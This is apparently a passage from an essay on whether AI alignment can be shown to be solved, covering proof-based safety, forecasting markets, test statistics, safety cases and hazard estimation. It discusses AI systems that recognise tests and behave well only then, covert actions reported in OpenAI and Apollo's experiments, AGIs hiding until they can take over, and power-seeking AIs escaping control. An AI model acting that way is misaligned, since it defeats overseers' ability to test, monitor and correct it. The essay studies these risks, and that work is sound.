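The research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, aims to prove that an AI is safe. It has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct. The proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm, which is the kind of guarantee that strong alignment needs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the builders need only one useful AI that comes with a proof and don't have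 to judge every possible AI.

But as Großmann points out, the guarantee depends on the specification and the world model, and he considers it a strong assumption that anyone can model an open and changing world accurately enough. Even a computer can differ from its model. A proof about software may assume that the contents of memory change only when a program writes to them. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of certain memory chips could change bits in neighbouring rows, and others soon used this effect to take control of computers. A proof that relied on that assumption would still be mathematically valid, but it would describe a slightly different machine from the real one.

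Suppose a proof limits the risk of catastrophe to 0.1 percent if the world model is right. Suppose also that the model has a 5 percent chance of omitting something important, and that the risk is 50 percent in that case. The total risk is then about 2.6 percent, well above the 1 percent bound. Even a proof that ruled out catastrophe under a correct model would reduce the total only to 2.5 percent, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the model omits something important.

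A proof about A's AGI also doesn't constrain B. A related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which Melo and colleagues support, includes hardware that provably complies with safety rules. If such hardware ran only systems with a valid proof, and B couldn't get any other hardware, the guarantee would cover B too. But governments would have to control chips about as strictly as they would to enforce a ban.

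### Zero risk and low risk

No approach can reduce the risk to zero. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a verified program, a proof checker can contain a bug, and a later government can repeal a ban. If solving alignment meant guaranteeing that unaligned AGI would never cause a catastrophe, nobody could solve it.

It is much harder to show that people can't keep the total risk below 1 percent, because the yearly risks would have to add up to more than that in every world people could reach. The theorems of Turing, Rice and Löb can't show this, since they don't deal with the probability of catastrophe. They limit what people can prove about AI systems, which makes it harder to know how low the risk is. Ellen and Landry's argument concerns danger over time, but it doesn't rule out a world where people prevent self-sustaining AGI, and it doesn't show that correction must fail if they build it.

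Nobody has shown that people can meet the bound, either. A safe world that never builds AGI is easy to describe, but people would have to reach it from a world in which many companies and governments are already trying to build AGI.

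## Whether anyone could know that the risk had ended

A world could meet the 1 percent bound without anyone realising it, or people could believe they had met it when they hadn't. Lifting a halt too early could kill everyone, while keeping it a century longer than necessary would mean losing a century of cures and wealth. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that by default nobody will be sure whether researchers can align superhuman systems, so people will have to either gamble on deploying one or block it, without knowing which is right.

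### How forecasters decide what counts as solved

People who bet on a question have to agree beforehand on what will settle it, so forecasting websites contain some of the most specific definitions of "solved". Most of these definitions concern one system or one company.

The Metaculus question *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* is about which of two events will come first. Bostrom uses "control problem" for the problem a project has in keeping its own superintelligence under control. "Weak" AGI only has to pass a modest set of tests, including a school exam and an old video game. A solution that arrived a year after weak AGI would be too late to count, so forecasters could still think the problem soluble despite the low forecast of 1 percent. The average forecast was 4.5 percent, so a minority were much more hopeful. Even if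 the control problem were solved first, laboratory B could ignore the solution.

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. NMorrison (2023), in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges …?*, turned this goal into a question that is easy to settle, but a company can announce a solution it doesn't have. Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align a superintelligence before 2030?* sets a higher standard by requiring OpenAI's leaders to agree, with at least 95 percent confidence, that their existing methods would produce a safe and aligned superintelligence. If they were exactly 95 percent sure, and that confidence was justified, the remaining risk would be 5 percent, five times the 1 percent bound.

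Another market, Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, left the decision to one critic. A trader asked whose idea of the technical challenges would count, because one side might call a safe pivotal act a technical challenge and the other a political one. The market's creator chose Yudkowsky's. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, and the creator resolved the market as "no" after Yudkowsky reposted a message about it.

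Under the explicit rules of Manifold's market *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, the optimistic answer is correct if Anthropic says that fairly simple techniques seem to be enough, even if Anthropic still fears a catastrophe because other developers don't use them.

Surveys of experts don't depend on one company's claims. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 …?* (2025) collects forecasts of the share who will think the methods available then are good enough. The median forecast was 31 percent in July 2025, 41 percent that September and 20 percent by June 2026. Fewer than forty people had made forecasts, so these swings may not mean much. The forecasts are also only about expert opinion, and a majority of experts could be wrong about whether the methods are good enough.

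*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asks whether, by 2070, there will be an AGI that does well on the best alignment tests and that experts believe is aligned. A single such system anywhere would make the answer yes.

They also measured how much the answers to different questions would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Eight forecasters, nearly all with official records of exceptional accuracy, rated the questions. The question of whether Superalignment had succeeded scored only 0.28 percent of the maximum possible information. The question of whether AI would cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.34 percent. The measure accounts for how likely each answer is, so a question can score low because everyone expects the same answer. Suppose somebody puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent,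 thinks success would halve it and gives success a 1 percent chance. They will almost certainly learn that the project failed, which raises their estimate only to 10.05 percent.

Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?* comes closest to describing a condition of the world. A year after AGI arrives, the market's creator will judge whether at least 90 percent of leading AI developers have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. The plan must be about as detailed as the Apollo programme's was two years before the moon landing. Two thirds of well-informed people must also think the plan's benefits substantially outweigh its risks and delaying for more safety research would hardly help. A plan with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone could pass if its benefits seemed large enough, and B could be among the developers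 who rejected it.

The creator intends to ask three leading AIs for a verdict, then check it against forecasts of the chance of catastrophe and discussions among human experts. The checks matter because an unaligned AI would have a reason to call the plan safe.

Forecasters can also predict what happens to the world directly, as will_aldred (2024) invited them to do in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* But people could survive five years by luck, or survive and still lose control. Nobody would be left to reward a correct forecast of extinction, either. Even a forecast of 2 percent isn't reassuring if the same risk recurs every five years, because humanity would then have less than a 2 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

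Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures* includes one about a treaty between governments. A treaty is easier to check for than the absence of danger, but it could count even if it only monitored AI development without limiting it.

| What forecasters were predicting | Whom it concerns | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone solves the control problem before weak AGI | A builder and its own system | 1% | November 2025 |
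| OpenAI announces by June 2027 that it has solved superintelligence alignment | One company | 1% | June 2026 |
| OpenAI says before 2030 that it knows how to align a superintelligence | One company | 21% | September 2025 |
| Developers agree on a clear, safe plan within a year of AGI | Most leading developers | 35% | October 2025 |
| The United States and China join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2035 | Two governments | 25% | August 2025 |
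| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | The world | 2% | October 2025 |

### What a clean record of tests can show

Engineers often estimate how reliable a system is by testing it many times. If the system fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance is about 5 percent when *pn* is 3. If *p* were above 3/*n*, the engineers would have at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, so if they see none, they can say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

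Three hundred tests without a failure therefore show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and it takes about three million to show that it is below one in a million. If one test fails, the testers need about 4.7 million in all to support the one-in-a-million claim. To show that fewer than one use in a trillion goes catastrophically wrong, people would have to use an AI a billion times a day for eight years without a catastrophe.

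The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, says companies must make AI "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors. Showing that improvement by testing alone would take millions of times as many tests without a failure.

The rule also requires the tests to be representative of the situations the system will face in use. For the first system capable of takeover, the most important situation is one where it has the chance to take over. Testers can't put it in that situation three million times and count how often it tries, because one successful attempt would end the testing and might kill everyone. As with a pivotal act, they have to rely on trials in harmless settings, where an AI may behave well only because a rebellion would fail.

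Researchers deliberately make some AI systems misaligned in harmless settings, to see which remedies work. Experiments on these "model organisms" can expose a bad method before anyone relies on it, but they can't provide a failure rate for a superhuman system, because nobody knows how closely the test systems resemble one.

Tests on many copies of one AGI aren't independent, because the copies share the same flaws. If every copy would turn against people on learning that the army's computers were undefended, three million tests that didn't include that news would miss the flaw.

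### Systems that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 percent of them, only 30,000 out of three million tests could reveal how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. A clean record then shows only that its failure rate in real situations is below about one in 10,000, a limit a hundred times higher than the one the testers believe they have established. They can't discard the tests it recognised, because they don't know which ones those were.

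The same problem limits how much a pass should change anyone's mind. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that an AGI is unaligned and hiding it. If an aligned AGI would always pass their tests and an unaligned one would pass 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9.5 percent. Passing a test that a deceptive AGI would probably fail would be much stronger evidence of alignment than passing thousands that it would pass.

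Real models already behave differently when they suspect a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an attempt to train two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding information that mattered to a task. Covert actions fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent in o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the training also made the models more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the models' awareness of being tested and more common when they reduced it.

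Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. If o3 never acted covertly in tests it recognised, and did so in 13 percent of the others, it would have to recognise about 97 percent of the tests for its overall rate to fall to 0.4 percent. The training probably also made the model more honest, but the headline figures aren't enough to work out by how much. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

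It is hard to give a single answer about how serious this is for testing in general. When *Community polls on alignment controversies II* asked readers whether safety benchmarks will become useless, one commenter could have answered anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how many benchmarks the question covered and how useless they had to be. A benchmark that no longer measures honesty may still catch careless mistakes.

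Testers can also read what a model writes while it reasons, which is how the investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned why the agents had joined in. This works only if the reasoning remains *monitorable*, meaning that a human or AI reader can tell from it when the model is misbehaving. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, OpenAI's published safety assessment of GPT-6 Astra limits how much further monitoring may deteriorate without new evidence that the model's alignment carries over to new situations. That implies that monitoring has already become harder. Demanding more evidence of alignment as monitoring gets worse is sensible, but much of that evidence would have to come from tests that the model might recognise.

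### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers can combine tests, monitoring and knowledge of how they trained a model into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In a safety case for A's AGI, developers might argue that it doesn't want to seize power, that it would fail if it tried, and that people would notice in time to stop it. They would need separate evidence for each claim. The proof of adequate safeguards that Altman and Brockman want would be similar.

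Safety cases are common in dangerous industries, and bad ones can do harm. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case should have revealed the danger. The people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for more than thirty years. Developers of AGI could easily make this mistake, since they will have years of experience with earlier models that were too weak to take over.

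Anthropic published an assessment of this kind in October 2025, on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. That judgment is careful, but it covers only one model, which Anthropic has since replaced. To compare it with the bound, someone would have to turn "very low" into a number and count the models.

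Apollo and OpenAI's experiment, Anthropic's judgement and the assessment of Astra all concern a developer's own models. Better versions of these could convince everyone that A's AGI is safe, but none would show whether B is about to finish an unsafe one.

### Evidence about the whole world

Survival alone is poor evidence that the world is safe. If the yearly hazard is constant, a century without a catastrophe shows only that the hazard is probably below about 3 percent. Showing that it is below 0.01 percent would take 30,000 years without one. People would instead have to estimate the hazard from its causes, by finding out how many dangerous systems there are likely to be (*L*) and how well defences would work against each one (*q*).

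Counting the groups able to build an AGI would put a limit on *L*. Inspectors could use chip sales, electricity use, published research and informants to find them, and could estimate how many they had missed the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose chip records reveal 20 projects and informants reveal 15, with 12 on both lists. The informants found 12 of the 20 projects in the chip records, or 60 percent. If they also found 60 percent of all projects, there are 25 in total. Together, the two lists contain 23, so about two are still hidden. The estimate is too low if projects that hide their chips also keep their staff quiet, as B would if it knew inspectors were looking.

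Relying on limits on chips or training requires evidence that inspectors would catch a violation. A treaty organisation could secretly set up mock violations and see how many its inspectors found. The 3/*n* rule is useful here because people can repeat the test and survive a failure. If inspectors caught all thirty mock projects, they would probably miss fewer than one in ten similar ones. But a government with its own chip factory might be much harder to catch than the testers.

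Defenders can also hold drills, such as ordering harmless stand-ins for dangerous DNA to see which companies fill the order, or staging break-ins and timing how long people take to shut down the affected machines. The drills should include the people who make decisions, since OpenAI's staff had alerts before the July attack and let the tests continue. But showing that a defence is weak is easier than showing that it is strong, because an AGI could choose an attack that nobody had practised.

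Near misses can help people estimate the hazard before a disaster happens. American nuclear regulators examine serious incidents at power stations and calculate how likely each was to damage the reactor core. AI regulators could do the same when an AI escapes its developer's control. McCaslin and colleagues describe one kind of incident to look for, in which developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it has been seeking power. Ten such incidents a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard. An AGI that was waiting for its chance would cause no incidents, so a year without incidents could mean that systems were safer or that they were better at hiding.

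Experts' estimates of the total risk still differ greatly. According to Transformer, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent in January 2026, while Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent. Ten years earlier, the median researcher in an AI Impacts survey gave a 5 percent chance that AI would turn out extremely bad. These are answers to different questions, so they don't show a trend.

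A lower estimate can also reflect new knowledge about a danger that hasn't changed. Dalrymple became more hopeful partly because current models were better aligned than he had expected. He may be right, but the world didn't become several times safer that month. To show that the hazard itself was falling, estimators would have to point to a change such as fewer unmonitored chips or faster responses in drills. It would help if several independent groups published estimates every year, along with forecasts of smaller incidents that people could check.

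Even then, the estimators would need to know how fast the hazard will keep falling. If it halves every year, the total future risk is twice the current year's, so a yearly hazard of 0.5 percent meets the 1 percent bound. If it halves only every ten years, the total is about fifteen times the current year's, and the yearly hazard has to be below 0.07 percent. No inspection can establish how the hazard will change over the next fifty years, which depends partly on whether later governments keep funding inspections.
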